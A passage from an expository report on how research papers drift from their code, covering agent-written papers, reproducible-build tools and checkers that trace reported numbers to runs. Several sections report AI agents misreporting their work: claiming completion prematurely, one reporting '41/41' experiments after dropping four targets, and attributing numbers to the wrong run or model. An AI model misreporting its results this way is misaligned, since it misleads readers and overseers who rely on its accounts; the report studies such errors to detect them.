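| Pham and Ghaleb | Description of the whole request and its individual messages (median) | 0.86 | 0.88 |

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to the code on every measure. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) found that agents were better than people at describing single changes but slightly worse at summarising a whole pull request. Writing a methods section is more like the second task, since it combines many changes into one account.

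All these differences are small, and similarity does not guarantee accuracy. "Adds a sigmoid to the scale" and "removes the sigmoid from the scale" have almost identical wording but opposite meanings. Pham and Ghaleb also measured the messages for single changes indirectly, by having a model write its own message from the code and comparing it with the real one. This may favour agents, because their messages also come from language models.

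The agents also had easier material to describe. Ogenrwot and Businge found that the agents' pull requests touched fewer files and contained fewer separate changes. Developers probably give agents different jobs from the ones they do themselves, so even a perfect measure of accuracy would not show how the descriptions would differ if the same developer did the same job with and without an agent.

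### Reasons to expect more mismatches, and fewer

The main reason to expect more mismatches is that nobody may have read the code. A person who writes an experiment by hand has seen each line at least once. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a 2026 study of fixes to agents' code, cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of review by a person. Maintainers can read code without leaving a comment, so the share that nobody read is probably lower.

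Human code often gets little outside attention too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares pull requests by agents and people in the same projects. Among requests with a recorded review, a person helped review 42% of the agents' requests and 47% of the people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The lack of a human author may therefore matter more than a lack of review. If a researcher accepts an agent's code without reading it, nobody on the team knows which details the methods section should mention.

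Agents can also increase the number of choices that need to be reported. Suppose a researcher makes 20 choices that affect the results and fails to report 5% of them, which is one omission on average. An agent that runs a larger study with 60 such choices and omits only 3% will leave out almost two on average, so its paper will contain more mismatches despite the lower omission rate.

However, agents also make it much easier to keep the text up to date. An agent can reread the program after every change, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that it can read and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. But most of the papers in *Into the Unknown* conflicted with their code even after the agents had repeated chances to review the papers.

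Agents can also leave better records than people usually do. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the paper with a package of code, evidence and research history, and includes a tool that records decisions and dead ends as the work happens. In tests, these packages raised the rate of successful reproduction from 57.4% to 64.4%. This modest gain shows that the packages are easier to work from, not that their descriptions are more accurate. Good records also help prevent mismatches only if someone checks the text against them.

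AI agents may matter most by making it easier to check papers against their code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals, and several praised the AI reviewers for examining the code. One AI reviewer had noticed that a program might not detect a feature of the data in the way the paper described. These are individual comments, so they don't show how often AI reviewers find such problems or raise false alarms.

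This kind of checking works just as well on code that people wrote. A team that wrote its experiment by hand and had an agent compare the paper with the code might end up with fewer mismatches than a team that used an agent for both tasks or for neither. A trial that compared only AI with no AI would miss this possibility. A better trial would assign the two tasks separately, so that some teams used an agent only to write the code, some only to check the paper against it, some for both and some for neither.

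## Generating the text from the experiment

A team can check a finished paper against its code, or it can generate parts of the paper from the code so there is less to check. Programmers and statisticians have built tools for the second approach since the 1980s. These tools are good at keeping numbers, tables and figures up to date, but help much less with the sentences that explain a method.

### One file for the program and its explanation

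In *Literate Programming* (1984), Knuth proposed that programmers write mainly to explain to people what they want a computer to do. His system, WEB, keeps a program and its explanation in one file, divided into short numbered sections that usually begin with commentary and end with code. One tool, TANGLE, turns the file into a program the computer can run, and another, WEAVE, turns it into a typeset document. The programmer updates both by rerunning the tools. Knuth argued that the program and the documentation are consistent because they come from the same source.

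This is true of the code printed in the document, which is the code that runs, but not necessarily of the commentary, which the programmer types by hand. Knuth's example program prints the first thousand prime numbers. The code sets 50 rows and 4 columns per page, and the commentary above it repeats these values and gives the total as five pages. If somebody changed the 50 in the code to 100, the output would take three pages, but WEAVE would print the new code directly below commentary that still gave 50 rows and five pages.

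A careful programmer would probably notice a mismatch, because the sentence and the code are so close together. Peng (2025) makes this more modest case for the method in *Tooling for Reproducible Research*, arguing that having both in one document helps the programmer keep them consistent.

### Reports that run their own code

Statisticians needed a different version of the idea, because their readers mostly want a program's results. Sweave, a tool for the statistics language R, runs the code while it builds a report and inserts the output. Leisch (2002) demonstrates this in *Sweave, Part I* with a dataset of cats. The report's author doesn't type the number of cats into the sentence, but writes a short expression there that counts the rows of the dataset. The finished report gives a total of 144 cats, 47 female and 97 male. If the data change, running Sweave again updates the counts.

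The next sentence of the same example mistakenly describes a model of heart weight "by sex and gender", when the code predicts heart weight from body weight and sex. Sweave ran the code correctly, printed the correct counts and typeset the wrong description between them. Readers can spot the mistake here because the report prints the command just below, but they would have to trust the description in a paper that showed only the results.

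Peng traces the development of these tools from Sweave to knitr, which added a simpler text format, and then to Quarto. Quarto's *Inline Code* explains that an author can set a radius to 5 in a block of Python, R or Julia code and have a later sentence print the value. However, Quarto generally can't evaluate inline code in a document's title or in the usual setting for a figure caption. Authors can write captions another way that allows inline code, but a number typed into the usual setting won't update when the result changes.

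### Notebooks and their saved results

A Jupyter notebook keeps text, code and results in one file made up of cells. The user runs the code cells one at a time, in any order, and the notebook saves each result below its cell. After an edit to a cell, its saved result and the results of cells that depend on it stay the same until somebody reruns those cells.

A notebook can show a result that its visible code would not produce. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example. One cell sets a counter to 0, a second adds 1, and a third displays 2 because the author ran the second cell twice. Anyone who runs the notebook from top to bottom will get 1.

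Pimentel and colleagues tried to run 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub. Only 24.11% ran without errors, and 4.03% reproduced the results saved in the file. Missing packages were the most common cause of failure. The researchers had to guess which packages to install for most notebooks, because the repository didn't list any, and they stopped any run that reached five minutes. Some of the failures may therefore come from the test conditions.

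These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the notebooks date from 2018 or earlier. Three later studies took different samples. Samuel and Mietchen (*Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, 2023) reran notebooks whose listed packages they could install. Nguyen, Gill and Gulzar (*Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?*, 2025) chose notebooks from GitHub projects that other users had marked as favourites. Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (*Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, 2026) ran each repository's notebooks in an automatically built container, which is an isolated software environment.

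| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without errors | Gave the saved results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 42,546 | 18.5% | Not measured |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 | 13.3% | 3.4% |

The last column does not show a trend. Samuel and Mietchen's 8.5% falls to 5.6% if the count includes notebooks whose listed packages failed to install. The 2026 sample is small and only partly random. About a quarter of its notebooks also used features such as random numbers or the current time, which can change a correct program's output.

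Nguyen and colleagues are more optimistic, and judged only about a fifth of the notebooks beyond repair. They repaired some of the others by having a language model write a substitute for a missing data file. A notebook repaired this way is useful for learning from the code but not for checking a paper, because it runs on invented data.

None of these rates measures whether the text in a notebook describes its code. Pimentel and colleagues did not study that question, although they mention a critic who found official Jupyter tutorials whose text explained the code incorrectly. They also found that 30.93% of notebooks had no text cells.

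### The software an agent says it used

A library's defaults can determine how an experiment runs, and they may change between versions. An accurate methods section therefore needs a correct list of the software, which agents often get wrong.

In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 ordinary programming tasks, such as encrypting a file or fitting a linear regression, in each of four programming languages. They told the agents to list every package their code needed, including packages required by other packages, with exact versions. They then ran each program in a clean container. If it failed, they showed the agent the error and let it try again, up to ten times. Once the program worked, they traced which packages it loaded and compared these with the agent's first list.

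The lists were worst in JavaScript. On average, about 49% of the listed packages were never loaded, and the lists omitted about 62% of the packages that the programs loaded. The lists were best in Python, where only about 5% of the listed packages were unused, but they still omitted about 29% of the packages that the programs loaded.

Different agents also listed different packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik measured agreement between two agents as the number of packages both listed divided by the number either listed. If two agents list four packages each and have one in common, their agreement is one in seven, or 14%. Codex and Gemini averaged about 7% on identical JavaScript tasks, the lowest of any pair. Claude Code attempted every task three times from a fresh start and never produced the same list all three times.

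Low agreement doesn't show that either list is wrong, because two programs can do the same job with different packages. An unlisted package may also do no harm at first, since the installer often adds it automatically along with a listed one. Nearly all the programs worked in the end, but a later install may add a newer version of an unlisted package that behaves differently. The study traced only one run of each program, so it could miss packages that only other runs would load. Its C++ figures mean little because many C++ libraries leave no trace once the program is built. The tasks were also simpler than machine-learning experiments.

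Better prompts may not solve the problem. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, asked agents for 300 projects, each "100% reproducible", and also found gaps in the lists. A safer source for the methods section is the list of packages installed when the experiment ran, which a program can save in the run record.

### Rebuilding the paper when something changes

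A report that runs its own code is convenient when the code takes seconds. Training a model can take days, so researchers divide the work into steps and rerun only the steps affected by a change. Programmers have long used a tool called Make to do this for software. According to *Toward Long-Term and Archivable Reproducibility* (2020), the first attempts at reproducible papers also used Make, and it inspired Snakemake, a similar tool, written in Python, for scientific work.

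In Snakemake, the researcher declares which files each step reads and writes. If one step turns raw data into a results file and the next turns that file into a figure, Snakemake reruns both when the raw data change. *How do users design scientific workflows?* (Pohl, Elfaramawy and colleagues, 2023) studies public Snakemake workflows from 1,602 GitHub repositories. DVC (Data Version Control) works similarly for machine-learning projects and also tracks individual settings, so changing the learning rate can trigger a new training run.

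Researchers can reuse the same steps in several papers. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025) describes a physics group that uses Snakemake and asks its members to keep common calculations in a shared library. Without a shared library, two papers could use slightly different versions of an analysis under the same name, as happened with the rewrites of GRU4Rec.

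Another tool, showyourwork!, uses Snakemake to extend the chain to the finished article. According to its *Introduction*, the PDF is "always in sync" with the code used to generate it. An author can have a script save a value in a small file and use a command to print that value in the text. This command also makes the file part of the build, according to the tool's *LaTeX stuff*, so showyourwork! rebuilds the article whenever the script changes.

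Every tool that skips steps needs a rule for deciding what has changed, and that rule can miss a change. For example, knitr can save the result of a slow block of code and reuse it. *Cache time-consuming code chunks*, a guide to this feature, warns that knitr will keep using the saved result after a data file changes if the code that reads the file stays the same. The author can fix this by adding a checksum, a short string computed from the file's contents, to the block's settings. Quarto's *Managing Execution* gives a similar warning about the results Quarto saves.

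| Tool | What it connects | What triggers a rerun | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweave | R code, data and the report | The author builds the report | Changes since the last build |
| knitr with saved results | A block of code and its output | The block's code or settings change | A changed data file |
| Quarto with "freeze: auto" | Each document in a project and its results | The document's source changes before a full-project build | A changed data file |
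| Quarto with an existing notebook | Saved results and the finished page | The author asks Quarto to run the cells | Results older than the code |
| Snakemake | The files each step reads and writes | A declared file changes | A file that nobody declared |
| DVC | Data, code, settings and results | A declared file or setting changes | A file or setting that nobody declared |
| showyourwork! | Scripts, values, figures and the PDF | A script or declared file changes | A file that nobody declared |

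Rerunning too much is also a problem. showyourwork!'s *Intro to Snakemake* describes a single script that runs a simulation and then plots it. Changing the colour of a line in the plot would rerun the whole simulation, so the guide recommends separate scripts for the simulation and the plot, with the plotting script reading from a saved results file.

Readers will often start from such files too, because few can afford to repeat the training. A build from saved results confirms that the figure matches the results file, but not that the training code in the repository produced that file. *Reproducible scientific articles* (2021), by the creator of showyourwork!, says that a paper whose build succeeds is reproducible "by definition", which is too strong a claim for a build from saved results. Readers need the run record to connect the results file to the training run.

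### Logbooks that agents fill in

A typical experiment tracker automatically records each run's settings and scores during training so that researchers can compare runs later. Trackio, the tracker that agents used in the ICML 2026 reproductions, also has a logbook, which combines these records with the agent's own account of the work.

According to Hugging Face's instructions, an agent runs each experiment through a Trackio logbook command. Trackio then records the exact command, the scripts, the printed output, the running time and the exit code, which shows whether the program finished normally. It also lists any result files the run created or changed. Once the agent has published the logbook, Trackio uploads new entries automatically, but if the agent edits the logbook's files directly, it has to upload those changes itself.

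The record has gaps. Trackio may shorten long output, and it doesn't save the agent's whole working folder, so the instructions require the agent to attach the folder separately. If the agent runs an experiment outside the logbook command, Trackio can still add a live chart of the training scores, but it doesn't capture the exact command, scripts or output.

The agent types its findings as ordinary text. In the instructions' example, the agent reports a score of 0.841 against the paper's 0.843 and types both numbers by hand. The run that produced the 0.841 may be on the same page, but the sentence would stay the same if the agent reran the experiment and got 0.79. Before publication, a script checks that the logbook follows the required template, with the right pages and attachments. The agent can override a failed check.

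Even so, a logbook should reduce one common cause of mismatches. The agent records each finding just after a run, with the output in front of it, instead of waiting until it writes the paper, when it may have only a summary of dozens of runs.

### A current number in a misleading sentence

A generated value can be correct while the sentence around it is wrong. In an invented example, a methods section contains the sentence "We trained with a batch size of 256," and the build copies the number from the configuration. Batch size normally means the number of examples the program uses for each update to the model.

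An agent rerunning the experiment runs out of memory. It halves the setting to 128 and tells the program to accumulate gradients over two steps. The gradient is the change to the model that the examples call for. The program now computes the average gradient for 128 examples, does the same for another 128, and updates the model once with the average of the two. If gᵢ is the gradient for example i, the update uses

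½ × [(g₁ + … + g₁₂₈)/128 + (g₁₂₉ + … + g₂₅₆)/128] = (g₁ + … + g₂₅₆)/256

This is the same average as before, so each update still uses 256 examples, but the sentence now reads, "We trained with a batch size of 128." The number matches the current configuration, but the description is misleading. If the author had typed 256 by hand, it would still be right. With 51,200 training examples, the agent's program makes 200 updates per pass through the data. A reader who follows the sentence will make 400, each based on half as many examples, and may well get a different result.

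In networks that use batch normalisation, an accurate description would have to give both numbers, because normalisation now works on 128 examples at a time while each update still depends on 256.

The author could have the build multiply the batch size by the number of accumulation steps, which gives 256 again. But if the agent later spreads the work over four processors, each handling 128 examples at a time, an update will use 1,024 examples and the sentence will still give 256. It is safer to have the program record how many examples went into each update and print that number. The author can also make the build stop if a setting that the sentence depends on changes. In this example, the sentence is correct only with one accumulation step, so a build that stopped at any other value would have made somebody reread it.

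Many mismatches don't involve a setting. In the FiLM case, the paper gave a formula, but the code applied a sigmoid first. A build could have updated every number in that paper and still left the formula wrong, because the configuration didn't record the sigmoid.

These tools can therefore guarantee that a printed value, table or figure is what the linked code or file produced, provided that the build is complete and the author declared everything it depends on. They can't guarantee that the author linked the right file, so a sentence about one experiment can still contain the score from another. Tracing numbers after the paper is written can catch that error. The tools also can't guarantee that the words around a value are true or that the analysis was sound. Two researchers needed more than 1,000 hours to reconstruct a flawed 2006 paper by Potti and colleagues. Peng points out that if the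 paper had been fully reproducible, they would only have reached the wrong result sooner.

### Having a language model write the description

A template can fill in only the values that its author planned for, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole sentence. In the batch-size example, a language model that read the code and the configuration could write that the program processed 128 examples at a time and updated the weights after every 256.

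Few tests of this approach have been published. The most relevant are audits of two research agents, ScientistOne and one built by Miyai and colleagues, whose method sections mostly matched their code. Both audits examined finished papers, and neither measured how well a model updates an existing description after somebody changes the code, which is what a research team would need most often.

Researchers could test this by taking papers whose methods sections they had already checked and changing the code in known ways. Some changes would alter the method, and others would only rename variables or make the program faster. They would then count how many of the necessary corrections the model made and how many correct sentences it made wrong.

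The second count matters because frequent rewriting creates many chances for error. A model that rewrites all 40 sentences of a methods section after each of 50 code changes will write 2,000 sentences. If it gets 0.1% of them wrong, it will introduce about two errors, though a later rewrite might correct them. A model that edits only the sentences affected by each change would have fewer chances for error, but it would first have to identify those sentences.

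The model should read the configuration or the logs as well as the code, because the code alone may show that a program can accumulate gradients but not whether it did. The model should also leave generated values in place when it edits a sentence. If it replaces the link to the configuration with a typed "256", the text will not update the next time the batch size changes.

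## Tracing each reported number to its run

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 211 results reported in agents' papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark and found 53 without proper support. Six of these were missing from the agents' files, and the other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only searches the agent's output for a reported number would miss those 47 errors. Catching them requires tracing each number to the run that produced it.

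### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 256 numbers from 18 papers and labelled each by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors and the other 211 were results. A result was "traceable" if a result file contained it as the value of the quantity the paper described, "wrong source" if it appeared only as the value of something else, and "not found" if nothing in the available files supported it.

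The annotators saw each number in context, next to the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files. They did not see the verdicts of the automatic checker they were helping to test. A second annotator labelled 48 of the numbers. The two annotators agreed on 94% of these after the first corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Both belonged to the research team. The sample deliberately included extra numbers the checker had certified. Correcting for this lowers the share of unsupported numbers with a wrong source from 89% to 81%.

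| Kind of error | What the paper reports | Where the value occurs in the files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from another run |
| Wrong model | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's fidelity, 0.99920 |
| Wrong aggregation | An average over three seeds | The result of a single seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for one version of the input | An error of 0.1437 for another version |
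| Unrelated line | An overhead factor of 1.57 | A timer reading of 1.57 seconds |
| Setting | A result of 0.1000 | A value in a training configuration |

The last two rows look like coincidences, since an agent is unlikely to have copied an overhead factor from a timer. Such coincidences are common in large collections of files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues shifted 1,351 reported numbers by seven units in the last decimal place, so 0.8749 would become 0.8756. About 87% of the altered values still appeared somewhere in the files. An invented number would probably appear there too, so finding a reported number in the files doesn't prove that the agent copied it from a result.

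The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the numbers have a plausible origin, such as a baseline's score reported for the new method, and only a few matched an unrelated line. The six missing numbers don't prove fabrication either, because some came from earlier literature and the agent may have calculated others while writing and not saved them.

The benchmark's grades also suggest that papers failed to match the work more often than agents cheated. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' breakdown of the integrity grades, items that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, and items that traced numbers to recorded outputs failed 38%. Items on hard-coded values, meaning results typed into the program instead of computed, failed 1%. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 passes through the training data when the logs showed 320, or ten random seeds when the agent had run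 nine. All of these grades came from one LLM judge, which may have missed well-hidden cheating, and a second judge was more lenient on a sample of the papers.

### How the checker works

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built follows fixed rules and uses no language model, so it always gives the same verdict on the same files. It reads the paper's LaTeX source, the text file that produces the PDF, and extracts numbers with at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. For each number, it also collects words from the surrounding 160 characters in running text, or from the row label, column heading and caption in a table.

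Next, the checker lists the numbers in the agent's result files, each with the words that identify it, such as a column heading or the name the program stored it under. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number can appear there without an experiment having produced it. It also leaves out bulk data, such as lists of more than 20 numbers, because papers rarely report a single value from raw data.

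A stored value u matches a reported value v if it rounds to v at the precision the paper uses. If the paper gives d decimal places, the condition is

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

For percentages the checker also tries 100 × u, so that a stored 0.0804 matches a reported 8.04%.

Several stored values may match, so the checker scores how well the words around each one fit the words around the reported number. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E is the set for the stored value, the score is

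s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

The numerator counts the words that the two sets share, and |C ∪ E| counts the distinct words across both. Suppose the sentence supplies nine words and the stored value supplies four, with three in common. The two sets then contain ten distinct words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If the stored value had 40 words around it and still shared only three, the score would fall to about 0.15. This keeps long, general descriptions from matching everything.

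A wrong number could still score well in a file full of similar results. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, made by moving the reported number up and down by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in its last decimal place. It then calculates

p = (1 + the number of decoys that score at least as high) / 11

The checker certifies a number if its best score is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. With ten decoys, p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if none scores as well as the real number, and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one ties or beats it, so the real number has to beat all ten. The checker labels a number "untraced" if it has no match outside the bulk data, and "unattributed" if it has a match but fails either test.

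One paper in the sample reports that a measure of entropy rises to 0.8749 bits. The agent's files contain 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits", a difference of 0.00003, which is within the allowed 0.00005. The shared words give a score of 0.38, and none of the decoy numbers, which range from 0.8739 to 0.8759, scores as high. The checker certifies the number, and the annotators also judged it traceable.

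Another paper reports a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. The best match is a setting in a training configuration, but its score of 0.11 is just below the threshold, so the checker leaves the number unattributed. The annotators agreed that the number had a wrong source.

The checker skips whole numbers because most of them are counts, positions in a list or years. This limits its use for methods sections, where many important details are whole numbers. It would miss the wrong counts of training passes and seeds described above, or a wrong batch size.

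### What the checker certifies and misses

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and the annotators had judged 78 of those 85 traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers the researchers had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable. A certified number can still come from a badly designed experiment, because the checker tests only where the number came from.

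| Method | Traceable numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value occurs anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 | 87% |
| Matching words, without decoys | 95 | 8 | 19% |
| Matching words and decoys | 78 | 7 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 | Not measured |

Checking only whether a value is present is nearly useless, since it accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in the held-out papers and 95% in the test half of the earlier sample. Comparing the surrounding words removes most of these errors. The decoys hardly change the result for the labelled numbers, but they do change it for the altered values, which resemble what an agent might invent.

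This precision comes with low recall. In the table, the checker certifies 78 of 158 traceable numbers, or about half, but that overstates its recall because the sample contained extra certified numbers. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that the checker certifies about a third of all traceable numbers.

An uncertified result is therefore not necessarily false. The checker left 126 of the results uncertified, and 80 of them were traceable. Treating all 126 as errors would wrongly reject those 80 to catch 46 bad ones. Among 37 traceable numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined more closely, 13 had the correct source but scored slightly too low, often because the sentence contained several results. For another 18, a different entry scored higher than the correct one. The other six were in dense grids of similar results, where a decoy did as well as the real number.

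A language model makes different mistakes from the checker. Given the same instructions and evidence as the annotators, Opus 5.5 accepted about 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 47 with a wrong source. The two methods work well together. Of the 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. A team could let the checker certify what it can, have a language model sort the rest, and send doubtful cases to a person.

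Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the benchmark's 135 papers. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. The Astra figure comes from only four papers. Better reporting is probably only part of the reason for the gap. If the checker recognised only a third of traceable numbers in every agent's papers, it could never certify 76% of the numbers, so it must work better on these two agents' files, perhaps because they label their results more clearly.

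The researchers found no difference in recall between Sol and the other agents. But they had aimed for about 40% certified numbers in their development sample, whatever the true share in each paper, and this would tend to hide a difference.

The benchmark's judge rated Opus 5.5 almost as highly as Sol for the integrity of its papers, but the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers. Only two or three of the judge's items per paper concerned tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reports its headline results correctly and is less careful with the rest, but they would need more labelled numbers to confirm this.

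### Recording the source while writing

Much of this searching would be unnecessary if the writer recorded where each number came from. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (2024) describes an early system of this kind. When its language model needed a value that the code had not printed directly, such as one in different units, it could write a formula using the printed values, along with an explanation. If a value was missing, the model had to write "[unknown]", which stopped the whole research cycle.

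ScientistOne, the research agent built by Meng and colleagues, first drafts an outline in which each factual claim carries a tag naming its evidence, such as a log line, a score file or a citation. A program checks that the evidence exists and that the headline score equals the best run's score. A language model then looks for contradictions and exaggerated claims, and another step corrects or removes the flagged claims. This cycle runs up to twice before ScientistOne writes the paper, one section at a time.

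Writing can introduce new errors, so sentences with numbers keep their tags until a final check. A tag might point to line 212 of the experiment log. The system compares the number in the sentence with that line, or with the three lines on either side, and accepts a difference of up to 5%. It rewrites or deletes claims that fail, then removes the tags from the finished paper.

Across 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims passed. Meng and colleagues found at most four real errors among the 12 failures. In one false alarm, the program compared the "80" in "80GB GPU" with an unrelated log line, and in another it read the subscript k−1 as the number −1.

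This 98% pass rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writer chooses the log line for each number. If it picks a line from the wrong run and copies the value correctly, the number and the line will still agree. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found this kind of misattribution to be common. The 5% tolerance is also too wide to distinguish close results. On one task, ScientistOne's best score was 26.26 and AutoResearchClaw's was 26.25, while the check would accept anything from about 25 to 27.6. The separate comparison with the best run covers only the headline score, which reruns confirmed in all 12 ScientistOne papers where the auditors could test it.

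Tagged numbers also don't guarantee that the method is described accurately, as ScientistOne's one mismatched paper shows. Meng and colleagues credit a cross-check between method and code with catching nearly all such errors. According to their appendix, however, the system checks a method claim by looking for similar wording in the experiment log. The mismatched paper wrongly described its method as a search guided by a language model, and a log of how ScientistOne found its program could easily contain similar wording.

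The tags in ScientistOne depend on the writer's own account of its sources. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that instead observes which files each step reads and changes, so the record does not rely on the agent's memory. Its recorder scans at most 20,000 files per comparison and records at most 200 links between files and a step. For any file larger than 512 MB, it keeps the size and time stamp but does not compute a checksum of the contents. A language model with seven billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at the usual precision, so the record could not prove which version of the model produced a score. The recorder marks these gaps, so readers need not take a missing link as proof that no link existed.

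ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper, which also means readers can't use them to trace its numbers. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) presents a method that lets readers trace a phrase back to its data in the document itself. A language model turns the phrase into a query over the data, and a programming language called Fluid tracks which data the answer depends on.

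### Graphs that connect claims to evidence

A tag connects one sentence to one source, but an auditor may also want to know what produced that source and whether anyone checked it. Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose giving every claim, draft, table and experiment log its own record, with links between them. One kind of link shows where an item came from, and another shows what supports it. For example, a sentence in a final paper may come from an earlier draft but have no data to support it.

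Their main example is a paper that claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points when the experiment log shows less. The system would extract the claim from the draft and link it to the exact row and value in the log. A checker would compare the two numbers, label the claim "unsupported" and save both values. A reviewer could then ask for a list of all unsupported claims instead of reading thousands of model calls. If the agent later corrected the claim, the system would keep the old version and its verdict.

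Yin and colleagues describe a design for such a checker but have not tested it. *Paper Pilot* (2026) proposes similar links from each number, plot and table to the code version, data, random seed and logs, but does not yet implement them in machine-readable form. It also points out that a citation can support background information but not a new experimental result.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a working system that runs alongside a coding agent without requiring changes to it. The system saves the agent's messages, commands and results, then groups related records into steps, and steps into phases such as planning, execution and validation. Labelled links show, for example, that a command produced a table, that a test checked a change, or that a plot supports a conclusion. A reviewer can trace a conclusion back to the original records.

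In one trial, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function's first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points in a network, added a safeguard and wrote another test. The final report mentioned only one passing test run, but the graph showed which test covered which behaviour. In the other trial, an agent analysed air-quality data. The graph linked the reported daily pattern to its plot and tables, a failed first attempt and the subsequent fix.

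These graphs rely on a language model to decide which records belong together and how to link them. The records are copies of what happened, but a "supports" link is the model's interpretation and may be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the original records visible and call the graph an aid to auditing. They present two examples and do not measure how many links are correct or whether building the graph twice from the same session would give the same result.

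### Completion gates

Agents often report that they have finished when they haven't. A completion gate is a program that checks the files in the agent's working folder, rather than the agent's final message, and marks the work as complete only when certain conditions hold.

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, use a gate for agents that reproduce a paper without its authors' code. The agent first lists the results it must reproduce, which Hans and Bilionis call targets. For each target it must supply the new output, a record of the run, links to the code and configuration, a comparison with the published result, and the result's place in the final report. The work is complete only if

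method records complete ∧ target records consistent ∧ report covers the results ∧ every target matched ∧ no target in progress ∧ report PDF exists

where ∧ means "and", so one failed condition blocks completion. The gate also compares checksums to make sure that the agent hasn't submitted a figure copied from the original paper, although a redrawn copy would pass. Runs that failed or that the agent later replaced stay in the record, which makes it easier to see whether the agent reported only its best attempt.

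Hans and Bilionis had Codex, running GPT-5.4, reproduce four papers on scientific machine learning three times each. All 12 attempts passed the gate, with all 158 targets matched. Hans and Bilionis then compared 39 of the numerical results with fixed limits, most of them based on the accuracy reported in the original papers. Two results exceeded their limits, one with an error of 4.8% against a limit of 1% and the other with an error of 16.4% against 10%. The gate had accepted both because it used the agent's own rule for what counts as a match.

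The agent also decides what goes on the list. For one paper, it listed eight targets in each of two attempts and 25 in the third, mainly because it treated the panels of a figure separately that time. Hans and Bilionis require a final comparison between the list and the paper, but the agent makes that comparison too. The same weakness led Claude Fable 5 to report "41/41" experiments after leaving four off its list. A gate would protect better if a person approved the list and the matching rules before the experiments began.

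The study doesn't show how much the gate helps, because no agent attempted the papers without it. It also tests the gate on reproductions. In new research, a gate could check that every number came from a run, but there would be no published result to compare it with.

### What outsiders can trace

All of these methods need records from the original runs, and most research agents are released without them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems, 22 of them from 2023 or later. Of the 24, 20 (83%) released their code, but only nine (38%) released random seeds or execution traces, which are records of what the system did during a run.

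The share that an outsider could use to trace numbers may be even lower, because either a seed or a full trace was enough to count. A seed helps someone repeat a run but does not show which run produced a paper's number. A full trace can show that, even if the run is too expensive to repeat.

The survey covers only 24 systems, and one person did most of the classification. A second person, working only from abstracts, agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials in a sample of ten systems. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs. They found disclosures of how the reported result was chosen for 16 of the systems (67%). For the other eight, a reader who traced a number to a real run still could not tell whether it was typical or the best of many attempts.

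## Using language models to compare a paper with its code

A program that traces numbers can't catch a wrong formula or a missing step. Catching these requires reading the paper alongside the code, and language models can now do much of this reading. Given a paper and its repository, a model lists each mismatch it finds, along with what the paper describes, what the code does and how the two differ. In published tests on real mismatches, models found from less than half to about 80% of them. In one test on a broader class of research errors, the best system found 99%. Much of this variation probably comes from how the testers obtained the errors and how they let the models search.

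### Building a test from known mismatches

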